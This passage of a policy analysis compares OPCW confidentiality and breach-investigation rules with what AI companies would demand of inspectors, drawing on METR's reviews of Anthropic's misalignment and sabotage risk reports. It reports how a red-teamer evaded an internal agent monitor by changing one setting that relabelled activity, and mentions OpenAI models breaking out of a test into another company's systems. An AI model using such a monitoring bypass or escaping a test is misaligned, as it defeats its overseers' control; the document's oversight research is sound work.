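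An official who emailed the report to a friend at the competitor would commit a breach, and almost certainly a violation too. An official who left it overnight in an unlocked hotel room would commit a violation even if nobody came in. The policy acknowledges that breaches and violations overlap considerably. The difference could matter in the invented case, because investigators might be able to prove that someone mishandled the report but not that the competitor got the name that way.

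Outsiders can also put information at risk. In December 2021, the Director-General told member states that intruders had damaged the OPCW's headquarters, slightly injured a security officer and breached the secure area. According to the OPCW, governments' confidential information remained protected. The Secretariat set aside €810,000 to start reinforcing the weakest parts of the building.

### How an investigation starts

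If a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the Director-General must investigate. The state should make the allegation in writing and, if possible, say what leaked, when and where, and what damage it caused or is likely to cause. Companies have no right to demand an investigation, so the company in the invented example would have to take the patent application to its National Authority.

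The Director-General must also investigate, even without an allegation, if there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, meaning specific facts that support a reasonable belief that one has happened. A company with an unhelpful government could therefore send its evidence straight to the Secretariat, but the policy gives the company no right to a reply.

A preliminary review then establishes whether there is a prima facie case, meaning evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable person to find a violation. The near-identical wording in the patent application would probably be enough, but similar chemistry alone might not be, since the competitor could have found the catalyst itself or hired someone from the company. If there is no case, the Director-General can close the investigation or consult the state that complained. If there is a case and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General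 must tell the Executive Council that an investigation is under way, but can give details only with that state's consent.

Investigators can interview staff, examine documents and ask governments how they handled the information, and the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex obliges governments to answer. Investigators can also consult company representatives whom a government nominates. This would help the invented company, whose chemists could best explain which phrases in the patent application were unlikely to be a coincidence. The Highly Protected marking would also help, because the numbered copies and written permissions would give investigators a fairly short list of people to start with.

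#### Interim measures

Once there is a prima facie case against a serving staff member, the Director-General can remove some of their duties, stop their pay or block their access to certain information. A serious case can lead to temporary suspension. The staff member gets a registered letter explaining the decision and how to challenge it.

If a government seems to be responsible for the leak, the Director-General can propose protective action to the Executive Council. If the suspect is a private person or company, the Director-General can ask the government with jurisdiction for help.

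These powers begin only once there is a prima facie case, but the Director-General should notify the staff members involved as soon as he or she decides to investigate. A guilty employee might therefore have some time to delete messages.

#### Two versions of the report

If an investigation takes longer than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report by the three-month mark to explain the delay. The report goes to everyone who will receive the full final report, except the people under investigation.

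The full final report stays confidential, but those directly involved can see it, including the accused staff and the state that complained. The Director-General also prepares an edited version that leaves out the specific confidential material, and any member state may request this version. The policy doesn't list the affected company as a recipient of either version, so it would have to rely on its government again.

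If the Director-General finds a breach, the report should assess how serious it was. The factors include whether someone acted deliberately, how much damage the disclosure did or could do, and whether anyone gained a private advantage. If there was no breach or violation, the report should clear the people accused.

### Sanctions, immunity and compensation

What happens next depends on who was responsible:

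| Who was responsible | What the OPCW can do | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Serving staff member | Discipline under the staff rules; waive immunity after a serious breach | Prosecute, if immunity no longer applies and national law allows it |
| Former staff member | Written censure, a ban on future OPCW employment, or loss of benefits such as those from its Provident Fund; waive any remaining immunity | Prosecute on the same conditions |
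| Government or its official | Demand an account of how the government handled the information; raise the matter with the Executive Council | Take legal action against the official |
| Competitor or other private party | Ask the government with jurisdiction to act | Take legal action under national law |

OPCW staff normally have immunity from prosecution for their work. The Director-General may consider waiving it only if a breach of confidentiality was serious and caused damage, and investigators have established who was responsible. Former staff may keep their immunity for what they did while employed, but it presumably doesn't cover a disclosure they make years after leaving.

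A waiver allows a prosecution but doesn't guarantee one. Governments decide case by case whether their own law applies. If the suspect lives in a country outside the treaty, the Director-General may need the Executive Council's permission before encouraging that country to act. Staff can also appeal against a waiver or a disciplinary decision.

If a leak cost the invented company €20 million in sales, neither the Confidentiality Annex nor the Confidentiality Policy would entitle it to any of that from the OPCW. Under the Annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for breaches by Secretariat staff. The Policy does not prescribe compensation and leaves it to governments, which may agree on arrangements with the OPCW.

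The company might sue the competitor under national law, if that law protects trade secrets. But it would need evidence, and the best evidence might be in the Director-General's confidential report. The company would then need its government's help to get the relevant parts released.

### The Confidentiality Commission

A government that is dissatisfied with the Director-General's report and has tried to settle the matter through consultations can ask for the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case. The Director-General can also ask for this if obstacles have stalled the investigation.

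The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Governments nominate them, and the Conference of the States Parties appoints them in a personal capacity. Their backgrounds may include law, data security, the chemical industry or dispute resolution. The current members' term ends on 30 April 2027, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

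Commission members may not hold any other office in the OPCW or its bodies. The OPCW may interpret this rule loosely. Its *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists an ambassador who joined the Commission in October 2025 among the Council's vice-chairpersons and coordinators, though he may have left the Commission by then.

The Commission can consider a dispute over a breach involving both a state and the OPCW, a dispute between two states that choose to use it, or any other confidentiality dispute the Conference refers to it. A company can't bring a case or be a party to one.

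The Commission's members first try to get the two sides to agree, preferably through mediation. They may form a smaller committee to do this, normally with one member from each region. If mediation fails, the Commission writes a non-binding report with the facts and its recommendations. Two states can agree in advance to binding arbitration, but the policy has no equivalent for a dispute between a state and the OPCW. In the invented case, a government that blamed the Secretariat could therefore end up with only a recommendation. When members can't reach consensus, they need a two-thirds majority of the whole Commission, or 14 votes.

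The Secretariat would be one of the parties in such a dispute, so the Commission needs someone else to manage the case files. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate body in The Hague, has had an agreement since 1998 to act as the Commission's registry.

#### Has it ever decided a dispute?

Probably nobody has ever asked the Commission to resolve a dispute. The OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had done so since the Commission was created in 1997. In 2024, according to the OPCW, its members rehearsed a case using conciliation and arbitration, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration for the first time. The Deputy Director-General told them they were well equipped to act "if called upon".

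The Commission must give the Conference an annual report that includes the number of disputes it has resolved. The latest report on record is dated 31 October 2025, and the Conference noted it that November without mentioning any dispute. However, the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists only the reports from 1997 and 1998, so a case after 2016 is hard to rule out.

The Commission may have gone unused because few secrets have leaked, because governments settle complaints privately, or because they don't expect much from a non-binding report. Figures on breaches would help distinguish these explanations. The Director-General's annual report on confidentiality must cover losses of information and alleged breaches. In March 2026, the Executive Council considered the report for 2025, but the public record of that meeting contains no figures.

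### The Douma disclosures

The OPCW has published its findings on one serious case. It arose from a fact-finding mission into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, not from an industry inspection. The case is still useful here because it involved the same confidentiality rules and a disagreement among OPCW staff.

The mission's final report came out on 1 March 2019. According to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Syria's government at the time and its ally Russia rejected this finding. In May 2019, a website critical of the OPCW published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders from the scene.

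The Director-General opened an investigation in July 2019. The Deputy Director-General led it with two external investigators (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*). They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The investigation lasted until February 2020, well past the point when the policy calls for a progress report.

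#### What the investigators found

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two former employees Inspector A and Inspector B. Inspector A, who wrote the engineering assessment, had helped the mission in Syria but was not a member of it. In July 2018, he approached companies about an engineering study without permission, and the team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders.

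He then asked university professors for help, misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive. He said the drive held only public material, but a forensic analysis found information that was classified as Highly Protected when he handed it over. He also showed his assessment to at least seven Secretariat employees who had no need to see it.

Inspector B was a member of the mission but never left its command post in Damascus, because he hadn't completed the training for fieldwork. After he left the OPCW in August 2018, he kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff, some of whom had no need to know it.

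The investigators concluded that both men had broken the confidentiality rules. The OPCW called the breaches deliberate, premeditated and serious. But there wasn't enough evidence that either man had given the assessment to the website. Both had refused to cooperate, and Inspector A would not name everyone who had received the assessment.

The published report specifies no sanctions, although Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reported that both men might face legal action. The measures planned in the report are compulsory confidentiality training, annual declarations by staff that they understand their obligations, and a review of the rules.

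#### The replies

The United Nations (2020) circulated a summary of a former inspector's position around the time the breach report appeared, so the summary should not be read as a reply to the findings. He said there were serious doubts within the team by July 2018 that a chemical attack had taken place. He also said that he was not a whistleblower, that he still held the OPCW in the highest regard, and that he wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

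The Director-General, Fernando Arias, rejected the same label for a different reason. The Daily Herald quoted him saying that the two men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

Their supporters objected that the OPCW had investigated the wrong thing. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), an opinion article, complained that the investigation ignored the substance of the leaks and attacked the people behind them. Another critical paper, *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, alleged that the OPCW had suppressed the engineering assessment. SABC News reported a different explanation from Arias, who said that the assessment "pointed at possible attribution" and that the mission had no authority to say who was responsible for an attack.

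The supporters are right that the breach report doesn't settle the technical argument, which wasn't its purpose. Under the policy, investigators ask whether someone disclosed information without permission, so an inspector could be right about the cylinders and still commit a breach. But the OPCW also defended its conclusions in the report, pointing out that neither man had seen all the evidence. Both men refused to take part, so the report gives the OPCW's account of two of its critics without their detailed answers.

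#### Disagreement inside the OPCW

The OPCW says Inspector B raised concerns about a draft of the mission's interim report and then agreed in writing to the released version. According to Al-Bab, four of the six documents WikiLeaks had posted by mid-December 2019 concerned the preparation of that report, so the private argument over its drafting still became public.

An inspector at a chemical plant can record a dissent in the final report's annex for differing observations, though few people will read it there. Someone like Inspector A, who helped the team but didn't belong to it, might not have that option.

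The remedies the OPCW announced in 2020 all concerned confidentiality. The OPCW could also have given staff a way to take a technical disagreement to a reviewer outside their team who was cleared to see the evidence. This might not have satisfied either inspector, but it would have given future dissenters less reason to take their objections outside the organization.

### How much protection the company gets

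The rules probably deter some leaks. An inspector who sold the catalyst's name could lose their job and benefits and might face prosecution. Records of who had access also make it harder to leak a secret unnoticed.

After a leak, the company gets much less. It can tell its government about the problem and help investigators understand the damage, but the government decides whether to complain and whether to take the case further. Tracing a document can also be hard. In the Douma case, investigators proved that Highly Protected information had gone to outsiders but could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. If investigators couldn't identify who gave the catalyst's name to the competitor, nobody could be disciplined or have their immunity waived.

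The leak might not have come from the OPCW. The company's government also has the report, and officials there may be reluctant to start an investigation that could lead back to their office. In principle, the Director-General could act without them if the evidence were strong enough.

Suing the competitor may be the company's best chance of recovering money, but a lawsuit would be slow and uncertain, and other competitors could read the patent application in the meantime. The company would do far better to persuade the inspectors in March to write "a solid catalyst" than to pursue the leak in September.

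## What AI companies would ask of a report on their systems

No inspectorate has yet written a report on an AI company, but private evaluators have, under terms the companies accepted. Those terms are the best evidence of what AI companies would demand of inspectors, though the evidence is indirect. Companies would probably ask for more protection from inspectors than from evaluators, because they can turn down an evaluator they don't trust but could not turn down an inspectorate.

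### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has the fullest public record of any evaluator. It has repeatedly reviewed the risk reports of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has an internal version and a redacted public one. A long section covers misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

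Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR staff, reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. After hearing from Anthropic, METR changed some wording and improved a point of method, but did not change its conclusions.

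Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

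Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. METR told readers, without revealing the examples, that they made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. But *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), by the journalist 春夏冬, reports that the company cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

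METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research, followed on 5 November. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The two publications make an odd pair:

| | Review of 20 October 2026 | Assessment of 5 November 2026 |
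|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report, scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with researchers |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted far more when it had less power to do so, probably because METR had seen more information that the company would want to keep private. If so, AI companies will care more about redaction as they give outsiders more access.

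Other developers have accepted some of the same terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, often with access to other software. METR said that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

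Less is public about the terms government institutes get. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give its AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release. It did not say in the announcement who could redact the results.

### Checking the facts

Suppose inspectors visit an AI company and draft three findings. The first is that the company's monitoring software checks 80 per cent of what its agents do. The second is that an agent can escape the monitoring by changing one setting. The third is that a new training method, which the inspectors describe in two sentences, accounts for most of the latest model's improvement at programming.

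The company believes the first finding is wrong, because the inspectors overlooked a team whose monitoring runs on a separate system. It puts the true figure at 90 per cent. It would want to see the draft before anyone else does, and current practice suggests that inspectors would agree to this. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR and Anthropic read each other's drafts and both revised their documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed proposals so far for evaluators who work inside AI companies, also recommends showing the developer the report before publication.

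The evaluator also wants correct numbers, but has reason to worry that a company will use the fact-check to soften the conclusions or remove its own faults from the report. METR faced a version of this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether its models could automate research. Among other weaknesses, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey that METR already considered too small to show much.

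Anthropic then planned changes to its report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that reflected the changes, with an appendix on the differences, and advised readers to use the original. A company could accept this arrangement fairly easily because it gets credit for the correction, although it can't erase the mistake.

A right to comment before the report goes out would be enough for disputed facts. If the inspectors look at the separate system and still get 80 per cent, the company can give its own figure and reasoning in a comment.

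Disputes about wording are harder to settle by checking. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's assessment, points out that Anthropic was less definite in private, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

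Both phrases are accurate, but a company reviewing an inspector's draft would propose the more reassuring one. The inspectors should choose the wording, because a company that could veto such phrases would in effect be writing the conclusion.

### Trade secrets and security weaknesses

The invented company objects to the two sentences that describe its training method, though it doesn't dispute the finding about that method. The chemical company similarly objected to having its catalyst named. Adding a comment wouldn't help, because the secret would still be in the report. The company would want a veto over the passage, and Anthropic has in practice had that kind of veto.

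Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some information private. Malicious people could use some of it, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said the redactions to METR's November assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details removed were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

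The information a company wants to keep secret may also be the evidence an evaluator needs to cite. OPCW inspectors can usually explain why a plant isn't making nerve agent without naming a catalyst. But METR was trying to estimate the speed of research, and the most useful evidence included data that a competitor would like to have. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Readers can't see much of the evidence behind that estimate, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

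Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says readers should be able to examine an evaluator's evidence and reach their own view, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. Cotra also points out that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mostly from what they publish, since they can't easily exchange such details in private for legal and social reasons.

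This means redaction removes more useful information than it does at a chemical plant. A paragraph on how a company trains and monitors its agents might help a rival make its own agents safer, but it might also help the rival build better ones. The company has little commercial reason to carefully separate the safety information from the rest, and will probably cut the whole paragraph.

Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer would get a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information and the evaluator would keep editorial control. The developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions were material to the conclusions. The invented company would redact the two sentences about the training method, but the report would keep the finding that a new method accounts for most of the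 improvement.

This would still be a looser rule than the OPCW's, under which inspectors can insist on keeping a secret in the report if it is relevant to compliance. The OPCW's rule is workable because very few people read the report, whereas METR writes for everyone, including Anthropic's competitors.

Someone also has to check that the company redacts only secrets, and the evaluator is well placed to do that. In its review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them, which were intellectual property and public safety. For the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

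#### A hole in the monitoring

The second finding at the invented company resembles a real one. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. One of these systems covered only activity that it had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting gave the activity a different label, which let it bypass the monitoring entirely.

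A company would want to keep a weakness out of any report until it had fixed the problem, because an attacker could use the description, and so perhaps could an AI agent that came across it. The evaluator wants a record that the weakness existed, since it is good evidence of how carefully the company watches its models.

These interests conflict only for a while. The company needs publication delayed until it has repaired the system, after which the description is mostly of historical interest. METR has published this one. The delay needs a limit, or a company could keep a weakness secret by never fixing it.

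The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* has an appendix of several pages on how the company monitors internal use, including the important limitations of that monitoring. So inspectors could reasonably ask another company why it needed to redact a similar description.

### Who may read the report

An AI company would probably ask inspectors for two versions of a report, a full one for a short list of named people and a public one without the secrets. It can tolerate much more detail in a document with six readers than in one on a public website. Anthropic already works this way, since METR sees unredacted reports and the public gets shorter ones. In the 2025 pilot, METR could read Anthropic's answers to a checklist but could not publish them.

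It would also want to limit what those people could do with the full version. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work, restricting what they take off the premises and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts, which would presumably stop them from going straight to a competitor.

Companies also have a legal worry, because internal records such as incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once shared with an outsider. If someone sued the invented company over harm done by one of its agents, the inspectors' full report could be among the first documents the plaintiff requested. The company might therefore press inspectors to read sensitive records on site and copy as little as possible.

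Evaluators want their reports to be widely read, partly for their own benefit. Cotra argues that if an evaluator gives only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated properly, and a company could get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

A right to comment doesn't limit who can read the report, so the company would also want a veto over who gets the full version. Inspectors could probably accept that if everyone who had to act on the findings still received it. A veto over publishing anything is much harder to justify. Anthropic seems to have given up that veto with METR, which suggests that other companies could do without it.

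### Who may speak to the inspectors

A company can also influence a report by controlling what its employees may tell the people writing it. OpenAI is now in a public dispute about this.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.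 OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These accounts don't include what the researchers told anyone, so an outsider can't judge whether OpenAI punished candour or enforced a sensible rule. But OpenAI had let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, work on site for six days that summer to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. A company can welcome an evaluator and still want to control which employees talk to it, about what, and how.

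An AI company would therefore probably ask inspectors to go through approved contacts. That has practical advantages, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint someone to coordinate each review. But they also want evaluators to question staff directly and, in some cases, read internal messages. Staff know things nobody has written down, and talking to them lets evaluators compare the official account with what people experience. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present. Three well-publicised dismissals could make them more likely to do so, whichever side is right about the reasons.

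If a company controlled what its staff told inspectors, it could block evidence before the inspectors started writing. The right to comment comes too late to affect what evidence they collect. A workable rule might let employees answer any question within the scope of the inspection without asking permission, while the company's ordinary policies cover everything else they say to outsiders. The company could reasonably insist on knowing the scope in advance. Inspectors could record any refusal to let someone answer, as OPCW inspectors do.

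### Replying, and having time to reply

There is less evidence that AI companies care about replying in the same document, and a company whose announcements make headlines has little need to reply in an annex. At present, replies mostly appear elsewhere. Anthropic publishes its own risk reports, METR publishes its reviews on its own website, and McCandlish responded to the November assessment on the social network X.

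A company would need the right to attach comments to an official report that has a confidential version. The company can't answer a secret finding in public without revealing it, and the officials who read the full text may never look at the company's website. The invented company would want its explanation of the 90 per cent figure attached to every copy.

A right to comment meets this demand completely. It poses little risk to inspectors, except that a reply may contain new claims that nobody has checked. If the company writes that it fixed the gap in its monitoring last week, for example, the inspectors should be able to add that they have not tested the fix. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, so that readers can hold it to those commitments later.

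The time allowed is likely to cause more trouble. The OPCW's 24 hours for discussing preliminary findings would alarm an AI company, whose lawyers would have to ask engineers whether a harmless-looking number could help a rival work out something valuable. METR had access to Anthropic's information for the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Brinsa, and published a week later. Anthropic may have seen parts of the text earlier, so it may have spent more than a week deciding on redactions.

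Every week of review makes an evaluator's findings older. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which people would want to know promptly. If inspectors reported every quarter, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, a 30-day comment period would take up a third of the time between reports.

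Most companies would probably be satisfied with a fixed comment period, with extra time for security repairs. An open-ended period would let a company block the report by never finishing its review. Inspectors could avoid this by issuing their conclusions on the due date and leaving out only the passages still in dispute.

### Protection against leaks

If the two sentences about the training method reached a competitor, the invented company would be about as badly off as the chemical company whose catalyst leaked. It would want compensation, which the OPCW does not owe anyone. An evaluator could promise compensation in a private contract but might not be able to pay it. METR is a nonprofit, and one trade secret from a leading AI company could easily be worth more than everything METR owns.

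Evaluators face a real security risk. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for paid access to public AI models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. It still called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

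AI companies seem to put more effort into preventing leaks than into remedies for them. Anthropic gave METR's team equipment and a place to work, which should leave less of Anthropic's information on METR's computers. An inspectorate could expect similar requests and should agree to most of them, because the less information it takes away, the less it can leak.

If damages for a leak could bankrupt the evaluator, a company could also threaten to sue whenever the evaluator was about to publish something awkward. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and a large potential debt would be another kind of dependence. A company could fairly ask for insurance up to a fixed amount, and for the right to have someone other than the inspectorate investigate a leak. A right to comment on the report or veto its text would not help after a secret had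 leaked.

### What Anthropic asked of Congress

A company's demands also depend on what a bad report can lead to. Anthropic's preferences on this are unusually visible because, on 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in the US Congress.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

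A company could reasonably want to do without licences, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models and a licensing office might take years to approve them. But a company that can choose among unlicensed evaluators can also replace one whose report it disliked, which could influence the next report almost as much as a veto. Some existing rules require more. Charnock and colleagues cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must use "adequately qualified" independent evaluators, and Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

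The court requirement affects the report more directly. A judge would have to approve any ban based on the inspectors' findings, and the company could present its own evidence in court. With that protection, a company could probably accept a right to comment on unfavourable conclusions and use its vetoes only to protect trade secrets. The requirement is one company's opening position in a negotiation, and the company may settle for less. But if a regulator could stop a release based on the report alone, the invented company would fight much harder over whether its monitoring covers 80 per cent or 90.

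## What governments would ask, and which OPCW rules would carry over to AI

Under a treaty on AI inspections, a government would want to protect its security secrets and its companies when it was inspected, but would want as much detail as it could get from reports about its rivals. The same officials might have to argue for both positions.

Many governments both undergo chemical inspections and read the reports on other countries, which probably made it easier to agree on rules. But nearly all the companies with the most capable AI models are American or Chinese, so most members of an AI treaty would read reports without ever being inspected. They would have little to lose from detailed reports, while the United States and China, which have the most to hide, could refuse to join.

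### When the finding itself is dangerous

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

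*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the talks had been going on privately since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption itself.

If foreign inspectors had been at one of these companies in September, with a mandate to check what its unreleased models could do, the US government would have wanted the method kept out of their findings, and probably the discovery too. A rival intelligence agency that read even one sentence about a model finding a weakness would learn that the search was worth paying for.

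If the inspectors had found the same thing at a Chinese company, the US government would have wanted detail at once, for a good defensive reason. It would have needed to know which encryption was weak so that it could replace it.

The joint statement is a fair model for a compromise. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, that they do not affect the new post-quantum standards (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers), and that everyone should move to those standards faster. Defenders can act on this without learning the method. They can't check these claims, but foreign governments would find the claims easier to believe if international inspectors had seen the evidence.

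The timing of disclosure is harder to settle. The US government's public warning came on 2 December, months after the private talks began. If the inspected state fully controlled disclosure, other governments might keep relying on weak encryption for that long unless someone warned them privately. An inspectorate could have the right to send members a short warning after, say, 30 days, in wording it had discussed with the inspected state.

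#### Who may see the model

The US government has also restricted foreigners' access to finished models. In June 2026, according to the Cato Institute, it issued an export control directive suspending the use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so complex that it suspended access for all customers. A government that has done this would presumably be reluctant to let foreign inspectors probe an unreleased model. It would want to vet the inspectors, supply their computers and keep their notes on the premises.

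The US government already examines AI models largely in secret. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over how little they had disclosed about this testing (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then released 132 pages, which revealed the testing framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

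Foreign governments would have trouble relying on such evaluations. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is supposed to be independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese government evaluator. This distrust is the best argument for an international inspectorate, although the same secrecy makes one difficult to set up.

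### What European law gives the company

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already gives the European Commission some powers to inspect general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand documents from a model's provider, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the source code. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

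Article 78 obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. Article 101 requires the Commission to send a provider "preliminary findings" and give it an opportunity to be heard before fining it. The OPCW uses the same phrase, but under Article 101 the provider answers for itself rather than through a government, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

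The act also has a kind of range reporting. A provider must record a model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and give the figure to the Commission's AI Office on request. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Readers can guess that a listed model passed 10²⁵ operations, but they don't learn by how much. The guess could be wrong, because the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

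### The bills before the US Congress

Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI by early December 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
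| Who examines the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | The government must approve a model before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an inspectorate. Its evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally or releases them. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into developing them, so evaluators would presumably need to see figures such as training compute. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

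The bill's sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process" when they announced its outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but the announcement did not explain how a company would contest what an evaluator wrote. Evaluators who work in a company's building every day would hear its objections early, but they might also get used to its way of seeing things.

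#### How a company would answer under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a detailed procedure. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so the details may have changed.

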